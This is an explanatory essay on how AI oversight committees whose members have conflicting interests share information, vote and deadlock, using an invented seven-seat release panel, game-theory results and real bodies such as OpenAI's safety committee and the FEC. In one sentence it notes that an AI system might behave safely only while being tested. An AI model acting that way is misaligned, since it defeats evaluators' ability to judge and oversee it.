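# Oversight committees whose members want different things: how they work, why they fail, and how to design them for AI

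## What is an oversight committee, and what do its members want?

An oversight committee is a group that reviews the conduct of an organisation or an industry and can advise on it, approve it or block it. Hospitals have long used such committees to vet experiments on patients. Over the past decade AI companies have set up some of their own, and some of the largest companies now plan a committee that would oversee more than one company.

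The members of an oversight committee rarely all want the same thing. One may work for the company under review, another for its competitor, and a third for a charity that campaigns against the product. These differences affect what members tell each other and how they vote, and can make the committee fail.

### What a committee can do

Committees with similar names can hold very different powers. The weakest is the power to advise, because leaders can ignore advice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told O'Brien and Lerman that the chief executive decides which suggestions to take up (*Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*).

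A committee that can publish its views has somewhat more leverage, because outsiders can then put pressure on the company. The ethics board of Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, for example, published two annual reports.

If a committee has the power to approve, nothing should go ahead until it agrees, but people can ignore that power in practice. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed AI systems before release. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

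When a committee has the power to block a project, the project goes ahead unless the committee steps in. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, under commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The difference between blocking and approving matters most when a committee does nothing, because a release that needs approval then cannot go ahead.

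Finally, a body may choose the people who make decisions instead of ruling on individual decisions itself. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic has since announced that the trust's appointees form a majority of the board.

A company can divide these powers among several bodies. *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (The Star, 2023) describes a plan in which an advisory group reviewed safety reports, executives made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. A committee's powers can also change over time. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations and later turned it into an oversight committee of the board, as it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

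Schuett and colleagues note that an outside board cannot physically make a company comply with a legally binding decision, and that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. Even an advisory board has some informal force, because its members can resign in public.

### A panel with seven seats

An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A panel of seven decides how long a developer must test a new AI model before release, and whether to hold the model back once testing ends. The developer has a seat, and so do one of its investors, a rival developer, a campaign group and a government security office. Two academics, a law professor and a computer scientist, fill the remaining seats. Both are independent members, which on this panel means that they have no financial or employment tie to the parties affected. (Real bodies each set their own test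 of independence.)

| Seat | Gain from speed | Gain from delay | Testing time it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Earlier revenue, a higher valuation | Very little, unless a release ends in scandal | 10 days |
| Developer | Sales, a lead over competitors | Less risk of blame and lawsuits | 20 days |
| Law professor | Goodwill from firms that may later offer consulting work | A reputation for care | 40 days |
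| Computer scientist | Early use of the model in research | Support for warnings already in print | 60 days |
| Rival developer | A precedent for quick tests of its own models | Time to catch up | 90 days |
| Security office | A stronger tool for its own side | Time to repair weak points before attackers find them | 120 days |
| Campaign group | Almost nothing | A win to show its supporters | 180 days |

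The numbers above are made up, but people do argue about how long the government should have access to a model before its release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. National security agencies lead the review, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, and no panel votes.

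A developer's wait can be longer than the official 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the 30 days come before a company shares a model with trusted partners, and the public usually gets it later still. Competition makes each week of delay matter more. While racing Google, Meta and xAI, OpenAI at one point gave its safety testers days, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a Financial Times report relayed in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The security office's motive for delay matches a concern Fenwick reports among officials, that attackers could use such models to find and exploit weaknesses before defenders knew of the threat.

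The rival has the least stable position of the seven. It gains from holding this model back, but any rule it votes for will apply to its own next model. Developers also don't form a bloc in practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety body, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

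### Evidence, values and private interests

Members of a committee can disagree because they read the evidence differently, hold different values, or have different private interests. A private interest is anything that a member, or whoever appointed or pays the member, would gain or lose from the decision but the public would not.

A small piece of arithmetic shows how these differ. Let B be the benefit to the public of releasing the model now, and H the size of the harm that a faulty model could do. Let p be a member's estimate of the chance of that harm, and w the weight that the member gives to harm as against benefit. Let s be the member's private gain from release, which is negative if release costs the member something. The member favours release when

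B + s > w × p × H

Suppose the benefit B is 10 and the harm H is 1,000, and three members of the panel vote to hold the model back. The computer scientist has studied the test results and puts the chance of harm at 2%, with a weight of 1 and no private stake. That gives an expected harm of 20 against a benefit of 10. The campaign group accepts a much lower estimate of 0.6% but counts harm double, which gives a weighted harm of 12. The rival also puts the chance at 0.6% but gives harm a weight of 1, so it expects release to bring the public a net benefit of 4. It still votes against release because it would lose 5 in business, which is more than that net benefit.

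The three votes look identical from outside. The members may also give the same reason, that the model needs more testing, since the rival has good reason not to mention its sales. Schuett and colleagues separate the other two sources of disagreement when they explain why assessing AI risk is hard. Some of the difficulty is factual, because the risks change quickly and a system might one day behave safely only while being tested. But someone also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by testing.

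These disagreements need different remedies. If better tests persuade the computer scientist that the chance of harm is 0.6%, the computer scientist's vote will change. The same tests won't change the campaign group's vote, because it already believed the lower figure. That disagreement has to be settled by a vote, or by a mandate that fixes the acceptable level of risk before any particular model comes up. The usual remedy for the rival is recusal, which means withdrawing from matters in which a member has an interest. Changing who pays or appoints the member might also work.

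Choosing the wrong remedy can make things worse. If the panel answers the rival's objection by ordering another month of tests, the rival gets the month it wanted. If the panel treats the campaign group's values as a conflict of interest and removes the group, it loses a view that some of the public holds. Real members are harder to sort than these three, because people whose salary depends on a belief often hold it sincerely.

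### Where private interests come from

Money is the obvious influence on what members want, and it can come as shares or fees as well as salaries or bribes. Companies often pay directors in shares, which Anthropic cites in explaining why ordinary boards tend to favour stockholders. A fee for sitting on the committee can also influence members, who are more likely to worry about losing a large sum than a small one. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended, while members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, reportedly receive six-figure pay.

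An employer can influence a committee member without giving instructions. The developer's representative on the panel, for example, goes back to colleagues whose bonuses may depend on the release date. Whoever appoints a member has similar influence if they can also remove the member or refuse a second term. On an ordinary corporate board, the stockholders elect the directors and can dismiss them, so money and the power of appointment both give directors reason to do what the stockholders want. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could use its funding of an ethics board to influence it, and they argue that nobody should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions.

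Reputation and career influence even members with no financial ties. The computer scientist has warned about such models in print and would find it awkward to vote for a quick release. The law professor may want work from technology firms in five years. The public shares the benefit of fewer attacks, but the security office alone takes the blame if an attack follows a release it supported, and it gets little credit when a useful product arrives early. This gives the office a private interest in avoiding blame, alongside its official public purpose.

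An organisation's cause is the hardest of these interests to classify. The campaign group's belief that AI companies take too many risks is a value, but its need to show donors that it fought and won is a private interest, because a sensible compromise at 60 days might serve the public and still reduce support for the group.

### Why seat interested people at all?

Filling all seven seats with academics who own no shares and want no consulting work would deprive the panel of several things, starting with expertise. Few people know how to test a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and many of them work for frontier developers, the companies that train such models. ETV Bharat mentions concerns among industry insiders that the US government's own testing centre lacks the technical skill and funding to examine these systems properly. Insiders have an obvious reason to say so,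 but they may still be right.

Schuett and colleagues observe that an outside board depends on public information and what the company decides to share, and that the company may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. Employees can find things out far more easily, but they are less free to speak against the company.

Giving people a part in decisions that affect them also makes them more likely to accept the outcome, which matters in a voluntary scheme because developers can leave. When Anthropic gave its trust the power to elect directors, it also created a board seat for newer investors. For the whole industry, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the brokerage industry funds FINRA and a government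 agency supervises it. The supervisor is important to that design, but the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would lack one, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Members with a stake in the decision may also check each other. If the developer presents a flattering test result, the rival probably knows how such a result can be produced and has a motive to tell the panel. This works only while their interests conflict. The developer, the investor and the rival might all gain from a proposal to shorten testing for every company, and with three of the seven votes they would need just one more to pass it. Critics of such panels fear this outcome. Political scientists call it capture, which means control of an oversight body by those it is meant to oversee.

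### The rules that turn wishes into decisions

What seven people want does not settle what their panel decides. The result also depends on a handful of rules.

The status quo is what stays in force if the committee decides nothing. Suppose that for the seven-seat panel, it is a rule that the developer may release its model after 30 days of testing. The voting threshold is the number of votes needed to adopt a decision, here four. Five members want more than 30 days, so a proposal for 45 days passes. If the threshold were six, the proposal would fail because the developer and the investor both prefer 30.

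Those two members would then hold a veto together. A veto player is a member or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. If the panel required unanimity, each of the seven members would be a veto player, and the investor alone could keep the 30-day rule indefinitely.

A default rule fixes in advance what happens if the committee fails to decide in time. The panel's rule might let the developer release the model on day 30 if no vote has taken place, so the investor would gain from long meetings. The campaign group would gain from them if the rule instead kept the model off the market until the panel voted. The American order resembles the first arrangement. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer that reaches no agreement with the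 government may therefore still release its model.

A quorum is the number of members who must be in office or present for a decision to be valid. Suppose the panel's quorum is five and recused members do not count towards it. The developer, the investor and the rival all have money at stake, so a strict recusal rule excludes all three. That leaves four members, too few to vote. On day 30 the default rule applies, and the developer and the investor get the release they wanted by complying with the ethics rules.

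Lowering the quorum to four solves only part of the problem. If the threshold stays at four votes, every remaining member has a veto. If the panel requires a majority of those present, as Meta's Oversight Board does, three votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues argue more generally that requiring too high a majority or quorum can bias a board towards inaction.

### Three ways to fail

A committee can mistakenly release a model that causes harm that another month of testing would have revealed, or hold back a model that is safe and useful. Needless delay attracts less attention, because the people who would have benefited seldom know what they missed.

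A committee can also make no decision, which is different from deciding to leave things alone, because a majority may want a change and still be unable to adopt it. The default rule or the status quo then applies, and at least one member usually likes the result.

A committee can also end. Its founder may close it, or so many members may resign that nobody takes the rest seriously. Google's eight-member advisory council ended in 2019, little more than a week after its launch.

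Protecting against one of these failures can cause another. A high voting threshold makes it harder for a narrow majority to push through a bad decision, but it also makes deadlock more likely. Removing every member with a stake in the outcome may make votes fairer, but the developer might then stop sharing its test results or leave the scheme.

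## How do divergent interests distort what members tell each other and how they vote?

A committee can pool what its members know and so judge better than any of them would alone. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how large the gain can be. Suppose five people vote on whether a new AI model is safe to release, and each independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With seven such people the figure rises to 87%, and a large enough group would hardly ever be wrong.

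This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, depends on strong assumptions. Each person must be right more often than not. If the five were each right only 40% of the time, their majority would be right just 32% of the time. Their mistakes must also be unrelated, which a lack of financial ties doesn't guarantee. If all five rely on the same test report, they go wrong together whenever the report is wrong, and their majority is no more accurate than a single vote. Finally, they must all want the right answer and vote for whatever their own evidence suggests.

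Private interests violate the last of these assumptions. Suppose two of the five members vote for release whatever they find, while the other three vote honestly. The committee then almost always releases a safe model, but it stops an unsafe one only if all three honest members spot the problem, which happens 34% of the time. If half of all models are safe, the committee is right 66% of the time, slightly worse than letting one honest member decide.

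The damage is much smaller if the two biased members want opposite things. One always votes for release and the other always votes against it, so their votes cancel out and the three honest members decide, correctly 78% of the time. This partly supports seating opponents together, but the vote still doesn't use what the two biased members know about the model, even if they know more than anyone else.

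### What the others can believe

The committee could try to recover that knowledge by asking the biased members what they know. But much of what they say will be cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that a speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker wants something slightly different from what the listener wants.

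Their model has one informed speaker and one listener who makes the decision. Here the developer can be the speaker, and the panel can act as a single listener. The right testing time for an AI model is somewhere between 0 and 100 days, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the right time, and it always wants the panel to choose 10 days fewer. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the testing time the panel chooses and the one that side wants.

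If the panel believed exact figures, a developer who knew the answer was 60 days would say 50. The panel would learn to add ten days to whatever it heard, so the developer would say 40, and exact figures would soon be meaningless.

The panel can still believe a vaguer claim from the developer. Suppose the developer says only whether the right time is above or below 70 days. If the panel hears "below", its best choice is the middle of that range, 35 days, and if it hears "above", its best choice is 85. A developer that knows the right time is exactly 70 days wants 60, which is 25 days from both choices, so either message serves it equally well. If the right time is lower, the developer does better by saying "below", and if it is higher, by saying "above", so it has no reason to lie.

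Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in such a setting always takes this form, with the speaker revealing only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and repaired them, and the theorem stands.) The number of intervals depends on how far apart the two sides are. Put the possible testing times on a scale from 0 to 1, and let b be the gap between what the two sides want. N different messages are possible only if

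2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Gap between developer and panel | b | Most messages possible | Panel's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.05 | 3 | 13 days |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 2 | 18 days |
| 25 days | 0.25 | 1 | 29 days |

The last column gives the root-mean-square distance between the panel's choice and the right figure in this example. A single message means that the developer says the same thing whatever it knows, so at a gap of 25 days the panel learns nothing by asking. On the invented panel of seven, the developer is 40 days apart from the computer scientist, who holds the middle position. If that gap stayed the same whatever the tests showed, the computer scientist would learn nothing from the developer's unsupported claims.

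The intervals also differ in width. In the 10-day example, "above 70" leaves a range of 30 days and "below 70" leaves a range of 70. The panel therefore learns more when the developer admits something against its interest than when it offers reassurance.

Distrust also hurts the developer. Crawford and Sobel showed that before the speaker learns the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium in which the speaker uses the most distinct messages. A developer that expects to submit many models would therefore gain from being believed, so it might accept outside checks on its claims.

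### When everyone has evidence

The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model had no information of its own. On a real committee, each member holds some of the evidence and has a vote, so every member has a chance to mislead the others. In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen (2001) concluded that conflicting preferences lead members to manipulate, obscure and exaggerate what they know.

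Suppose, for example, that the developer and the campaign group each run their own tests and score the model's safety out of 10, and the panel has agreed to release any model that averages at least 5. The developer would accept an average of 4, while the campaign group wants at least 6. If the developer expects an honest score from the group, it can apply its preferred threshold by adding two points to its own score. The group can do the same by subtracting two. But those changes cancel out, so each side has a reason to shift its score further. They end up reporting 10 and 0 whatever their tests found, so the average is always 5.

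Li and colleagues argue that voting limits this problem. A ballot with only two options loses a lot of information, because a member who is nearly certain and one who is barely persuaded cast the same vote. But it also prevents members from exaggerating, so they can share some information through their votes that they could not credibly share as scores.

A member's vote still depends on more than its own evidence. According to Li and colleagues, members are more cautious about casting a crucial vote than they would be if they were deciding alone. Suppose either of two members can stop a release by objecting. One member's objection matters only if the other found the model acceptable, which is itself some evidence that the model is safe. A member who takes this into account will object only if its own results are worse than those that would make it object if it were deciding alone. Even so,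 Li and colleagues find that members do better with a committee than they would by letting one of them decide.

### Voting against one's own evidence

The same reasoning can lead members to vote against their own evidence, even when they all want the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* for juries that need a unanimous verdict to convict. Their argument applies equally to a committee that needs a unanimous vote to release a model.

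Suppose three members initially think a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each runs a separate test that is right 70% of the time. They vote once without talking, and one vote against release holds the model back. All three think releasing an unsafe model is as bad as holding back a safe one.

Consider a member whose test came out "unsafe". That member's vote changes the result only if the other two both vote to release, which makes it a pivotal vote. In any other case the model stays back regardless. So the member should ask what would be true if the vote mattered. If the other two voted on their test results, both of them saw "safe", and there are two safe results against one unsafe result. The chance that the model is safe is then

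(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 70%

The member's own test pointed to danger, but the best vote is to release.

If everyone reasoned this way all the time, the votes would carry no information and the reasoning would collapse. The stable outcome is a mixture, in which members with an "unsafe" result sometimes vote to release anyway. Call the chance of that x. A safe model then gets any one member's vote with probability 0.7 + 0.3x, and an unsafe model with probability 0.3 + 0.7x. A member with an "unsafe" result is indifferent between the two votes when

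0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3x)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7x)²

This gives an x of about 0.31. With seven members the same calculation gives 0.70, because six other votes for release are stronger evidence than two.

| Committee and rule | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of holding back a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 members, unanimity, all vote on their evidence | 3% | 66% |
| 3 members, unanimity, strategic votes | 14% | 50% |
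| 3 members, majority | 22% | 22% |
| 7 members, unanimity, all vote on their evidence | 0.02% | 92% |
| 7 members, unanimity, strategic votes | 19% | 48% |
| 7 members, majority | 13% | 13% |

Requiring unanimity to release a dangerous product would be the safest rule if members simply voted on their evidence. When they vote strategically, though, expanding the committee from three members to seven under this rule makes the release of an unsafe model more likely. A seven-member committee that decides by majority is less likely both to release an unsafe model and to block a safe one. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found more generally that unanimity can make both kinds of error common, that the risk of convicting an innocent defendant can grow with the size of the jury, and that many other voting rules do much better.

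An honest member's best vote can also depend on what the other members believe about a colleague's motives. Suppose one of the three members is the investor, and everyone knows that the investor will vote to release whatever the tests show, so that vote gives no evidence about safety. An honest member with an "unsafe" result then has only one other vote to learn from, and the two test results balance exactly.

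### When talking repairs the loss

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors don't speak to each other, and a single vote against conviction acquits the defendant. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), pointed out that real juries differ in both respects. If American jurors can't agree, the judge may declare a mistrial, and the defendant can face another trial. An equivalent rule for the release committee would require unanimity either to release a model or to hold it back, and a new panel would take over if the members disagreed.

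A member with an "unsafe" result can then be pivotal in two ways. If the other two vote to release, a vote against sends the case to the new panel. If the other two vote to hold the model back, a vote to release also sends it there. In the second case, the other votes suggest that the model is unsafe, which supports the member's own test. Given both possibilities, members may do best by voting on their evidence. Coughlan set out conditions under which they do, and found that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

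Coughlan also let jurors communicate before the final vote. If the three members hold a straw poll, each can learn what the others' tests found. Nobody gains by lying, because they all agree that two safe results out of three are enough. They then all vote the same way, and they are right 78% of the time even under a unanimity rule.

This works because the three want the same thing. Suppose instead that the panel decides by majority and its members are the law professor, the computer scientist and the campaign group. The two academics would release a model if two of the three tests came back safe, but the campaign group would release it only if all three did, and everybody knows this. The group's report matters only when the academics' tests disagree. If the group then reports a safe result, the academics will release a model that the group wants to stop. So the group says "unsafe" whatever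 its test showed, and the academics learn to ignore its reports. With only two usable tests, they are right 70% of the time, no more often than either would be alone.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) argue in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that it can help if committee members know less about each other. They claim that members will share all their information only if there is some uncertainty about what the members want.

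Suppose nobody knows which members are strict, like the campaign group, and which are lenient, like the academics. A strict member with a safe result is tempted to call it unsafe. If both colleagues are lenient, the lie may prevent a release that the strict member opposes, but if both are strict, it may prevent a release when all three results are safe, which even a strict member wants. A lenient member with an unsafe result is tempted to call it safe. That lie could persuade two strict colleagues to approve a release, but it could also lead two lenient ones to release a model that failed two tests. When members are suitably unsure which colleagues they face, the risk of each lie outweighs the gain, and everyone tells the truth.

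Constituency seats, which are held on behalf of named groups, exist to make members' allegiances plain. But when the other members know that someone represents a campaign group, they also know how to discount what that person says. Once they discount it, the representative has little reason to be candid.

### Does unanimity make people more candid?

Feddersen told Chen in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that a unanimity rule appears to promote discussion less well than some had thought. Many people expect the rule to force a proper discussion because the majority cannot outvote a doubter.

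Under majority rule, a lenient member who calls an unsafe result safe takes a risk, because two lenient colleagues might then release a bad model. When release needs every vote, that risk disappears, because the member can exaggerate, see what the others report, and still block the release if the evidence turns out too weak. If the lie wins over a strict colleague, the member gains. Since lying carries no risk and sometimes helps, the others have no reason to believe a claim that a test went well.

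Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a general version of this. Unanimity allows completely honest debate only if the members share the same preferences and all know that they do. Every other voting rule also allows it whenever unanimity does.

These conclusions assume that nobody can check what members say. Suppose members instead have to produce the actual test logs, so that they can hide a result but can't invent one. If release requires a unanimous vote, a strict member has no need to hide a safe result, because a single vote against will stop the release. Only a member with an unsafe result might want to stay silent, so the others can treat silence as a sign of an unsafe result, and hiding it achieves nothing.

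Under majority rule, the same silence is harder to interpret. A silent member may be a strict one hiding a safe result or a lenient one hiding an unsafe result, and colleagues who don't know the member's preferences can't tell which. Checkable evidence therefore reverses both findings, so that unanimity encourages disclosure and uncertainty about members' preferences hinders it. For an oversight committee, this means access to raw test data matters at least as much as the voting threshold.

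### Do other voting rules differ once members talk?

Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Deliberative Voting*, find that if committee members can talk freely before voting, every voting rule short of unanimity produces the same set of equilibrium outcomes. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no member can do better by changing course alone. Requiring five votes out of seven instead of four therefore doesn't change which outcomes are possible in equilibrium.

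The proof relies on members discussing the evidence, settling on a decision and then all voting for it. If seven people vote the same way under a rule that needs four or five votes, no single member can change the result by defecting, so a member loses nothing by going along. Under unanimity a single defector can change the result, so the finding doesn't extend to that rule. Austen-Smith and Feddersen discuss the theorem in *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, their own work on debate before a vote.

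This result may not carry over to real committees, because two rules can allow the same set of outcomes and still lead committees to different ones. The shared set also includes poor outcomes in which members ignore each other completely. The bloc voting also seems unlikely on the seven-seat panel, because the campaign group would probably vote against a popular release it could not stop, if only to show its supporters that it objected.

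Conflicting interests can also improve decisions. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee whose members can vote at each stage for one of the options or wait for more evidence. In this model, committees with more diverse preferences deliberate longer and decide more accurately, because it takes more evidence to satisfy enough members. When some members are impatient, deliberation is more likely to end early under a simple majority rule than under a supermajority rule, because fewer members have to lose patience to stop it.

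Chan and colleagues' finding on accuracy is most reassuring for committees whose members would all rather finish early. On the seven-seat panel, longer deliberation might reflect only the rival developer's wish for delay.

### What people do in the laboratory

The theories assume that members work out what it would mean for their vote to be pivotal, and that they lie whenever lying benefits them. Experiments have tested both assumptions.

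*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) gave groups of three or six people a task much like a jury's. Each group had to guess which of two jars it faced, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each person privately saw one ball, whose colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority, and others needed unanimity to convict. Some also held a straw poll before the binding vote.

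Under unanimity with no straw poll, many people voted against their own evidence. Those who had seen an "innocent" ball voted to convict 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts 31% and 65%, so people in the larger groups stuck to their own evidence more often than predicted.

That difference greatly affects the verdicts. If people with an "innocent" ball vote to convict 65% of the time, and everyone else always does, a group of six will convict an innocent defendant in about 19% of cases. If people with an "innocent" ball vote to convict 48% of the time, the figure is about 7%. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. The theory predicted individual votes fairly well but group decisions much less reliably.

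Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let people talk much more freely. They compared simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups of nine. Members of some groups had a common interest in the right answer, while members of others had conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different results, in the directions theory predicts. With discussion, most of these differences disappeared and decisions improved under all three rules.

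In discussion, people's messages consistently revealed their private information and predicted the group's decision well. Even members of the divided groups were largely honest, when in theory they should mislead each other at least some of the time. Requiring unanimity did not discourage people from sharing information, although Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model suggests it should. The benefit of discussion does seem to depend on communication being easy, because differences between voting rules return when experimenters make it costly.

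These people may have told the truth because they disliked lying, felt some loyalty to the group, or failed to see that lying would benefit them. Le Quement and Marcin (2020), in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, tried to separate concern for other people from limits on strategic reasoning. Their results fit a model in which some people are naive and others think more strategically.

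If that is right, laboratory subjects are probably more honest than members of an oversight committee would be. The developer's representative has colleagues to help prepare each statement, deals with the same panel repeatedly, and has far more at stake than a subject paid a small sum. The representative is therefore less likely to miss a profitable lie. Repeated dealings could also encourage honesty, since a representative whose claims prove false will find it harder to persuade the panel next time.

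## When do divergent goals produce deadlock?

Committee members who tell each other everything they know may still be unable to reach a decision, because they can agree on the facts and want different results. Whether they can act depends on how far apart their goals are, how many votes a decision needs, and what rule is already in force.

Suppose the seven-seat panel is reviewing an update to a model it has already cleared. Most members want less testing than they did for the original model, and nobody wants more. The developer wants no testing, the investor wants 10 days, the law professor 20, the computer scientist 30, the security office 45, the rival developer 60 and the campaign group 90. Members vote for a proposal if it is closer to their own figure than the current rule is.

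### The gridlock interval

Suppose the current rule requires 40 days of testing and the panel needs five votes to change it. The developer, the investor and the two academics want a shorter test, and the other three members want a longer one. Neither side has five votes, so the 40-day rule stays. If four votes were enough, the majority of four could cut the test to 30 days.

A panel's gridlock interval is the range of rules it cannot change at a given voting threshold. If a panel has n members and a threshold of q votes, it can lengthen the test only if at least q members want a longer one, and shorten it only if at least q want a shorter one. When the members are ordered from the lowest preferred figure to the highest, neither change is possible if the present rule lies between the figures preferred by the members in positions n − q + 1 and q. With seven members and a threshold of five,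 those are the third and fifth positions, held by the law professor (20 days) and the security office (45 days).

| Votes needed | Gridlock interval | If the rule is now 40 days | If the rule is now 0 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 days only | Falls to 30 | Rises to 30 |
| 5 | 20 to 45 days | Stays at 40 | Rises to between 20 and 39 |
| 6 | 10 to 60 days | Stays at 40 | Rises to between 10 and 19 |
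| 7 | 0 to 90 days | Stays at 40 | Stays at 0 |

The table assumes that members propose whole numbers of days and keep proposing until nothing more can pass. The last column shows how much the starting point matters. If updates currently need no testing, six of the seven members want some. Under a five-vote rule they need the law professor's vote, and the professor will accept anything below 40 days, because 40 is as far from the professor's preferred 20 as zero is. A first proposal of either 20 or 39 days would therefore pass, and the panel could not change it afterwards, so whoever proposes first has a lot of influence over the result.

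The model leaves out bargains across different issues. For example, the developer might accept 20 days of testing if the panel promised it a quick answer on its next AI model. The model also assumes that members lose nothing by continuing to argue, but real members sometimes give in because they need a decision soon.

### Who gains when nothing happens?

In the last row of the table, each member is a veto player, so the developer alone can keep testing at zero. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) used the concept of veto players to compare how easily governments can change policy. A veto player can be one person or a group, such as a parliamentary chamber that decides by majority vote. Tsebelis argued that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their goals move further apart, and as the members of each group become more united.

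Adding a veto player doesn't always make change harder. According to adambrown.info's notes on Tsebelis's work, an existing veto player can "absorb" a new one. If the panel decides by unanimity and an eighth member wants 50 days, the gridlock interval still runs from 0 to 90. An eighth member who wants 120 days would extend it to 120.

On the panel, three members who always vote together are a veto player under a five-vote rule, because the other four can't reach the threshold without them. Their veto is most useful to them when they like the rule in force. The developer, the investor and the law professor could keep testing at zero by refusing every proposal, without persuading anybody. If the rule were 90 days, they would need two more votes to shorten it.

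A member can therefore benefit from deadlock without openly defending the outcome. The developer might say it supports testing but finds each proposal badly drafted. Some of those complaints may be fair, which makes it hard for the other members to tell whether the developer is negotiating or stalling.

### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's rule

Members may even reject a change that all of them would currently prefer. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) studied repeated bargaining in which preferences change over time and each agreement stays in force until members replace it. They found that members disagree more often than they would if the status quo did not depend on their earlier decisions.

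For example, suppose that under the five-vote rule the panel cannot lengthen the test without the law professor's vote or shorten it without the security office's. Each year these two members choose between a short test and a long one. In half of all years the danger is moderate, and the professor prefers the short test by 4 points while the office prefers the long one by 4. In the other years the danger is clearly high or clearly low, and they agree on which test is better.

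This year the danger is high, but the short test is in force. Both members think the long test would be better this year, the professor by 1 point. But there is a 50% chance that the danger will be moderate next year. The security office would then refuse to return to the short test, and the professor would lose 4 points. Looking only one year ahead, the professor expects to gain 1 point this year and lose 2 next year, so the professor votes against the long test.

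The professor would support the long test if it expired after a year and the short one returned automatically. Without an expiry date, by voting for it, the professor would also give the security office a veto over any return to the short test.

Dziuda and Loeper show that under certain conditions this problem can stop agreement completely, even between people with very similar preferences, if they care enough about the future. Members of a permanent oversight committee have good reason to care, since each ruling may set the starting point for years of later decisions.

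### Six commissioners, four votes

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. It needs four votes for actions such as opening an investigation or making a rule, according to Mondaq's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum*. Republicans and Democrats have usually held three seats each, so neither party can act alone.

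With six members and a threshold of four, the gridlock interval runs from the third member's preferred position to the fourth's. If the two parties want different levels of enforcement, these members are the most moderate Republican and the most moderate Democrat. The same voting rule should therefore produce few deadlocks when those two commissioners want similar levels of enforcement and many when their preferences are far apart.

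The commission's history fits this prediction. In the four years ending in 2007, commissioners held 2,600 votes on enforcement and deadlocked on 1% of them. Over the next four years, under the same four-vote rule, they held only 760 and deadlocked on more than 13%. Public Citizen, a group that favours stronger enforcement, gave these figures to The Washington Times (2012).

Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic commissioner from 2002 until 2025, blamed the change on three Republicans who joined in 2008 and began to vote as a bloc. She described their attitude to the Investigative Reporting Workshop as "You can agree with us or we can split. Either way, we win." Her account is partisan, but a split does suit commissioners who want less enforcement, because the commission can't investigate unless it agrees to.

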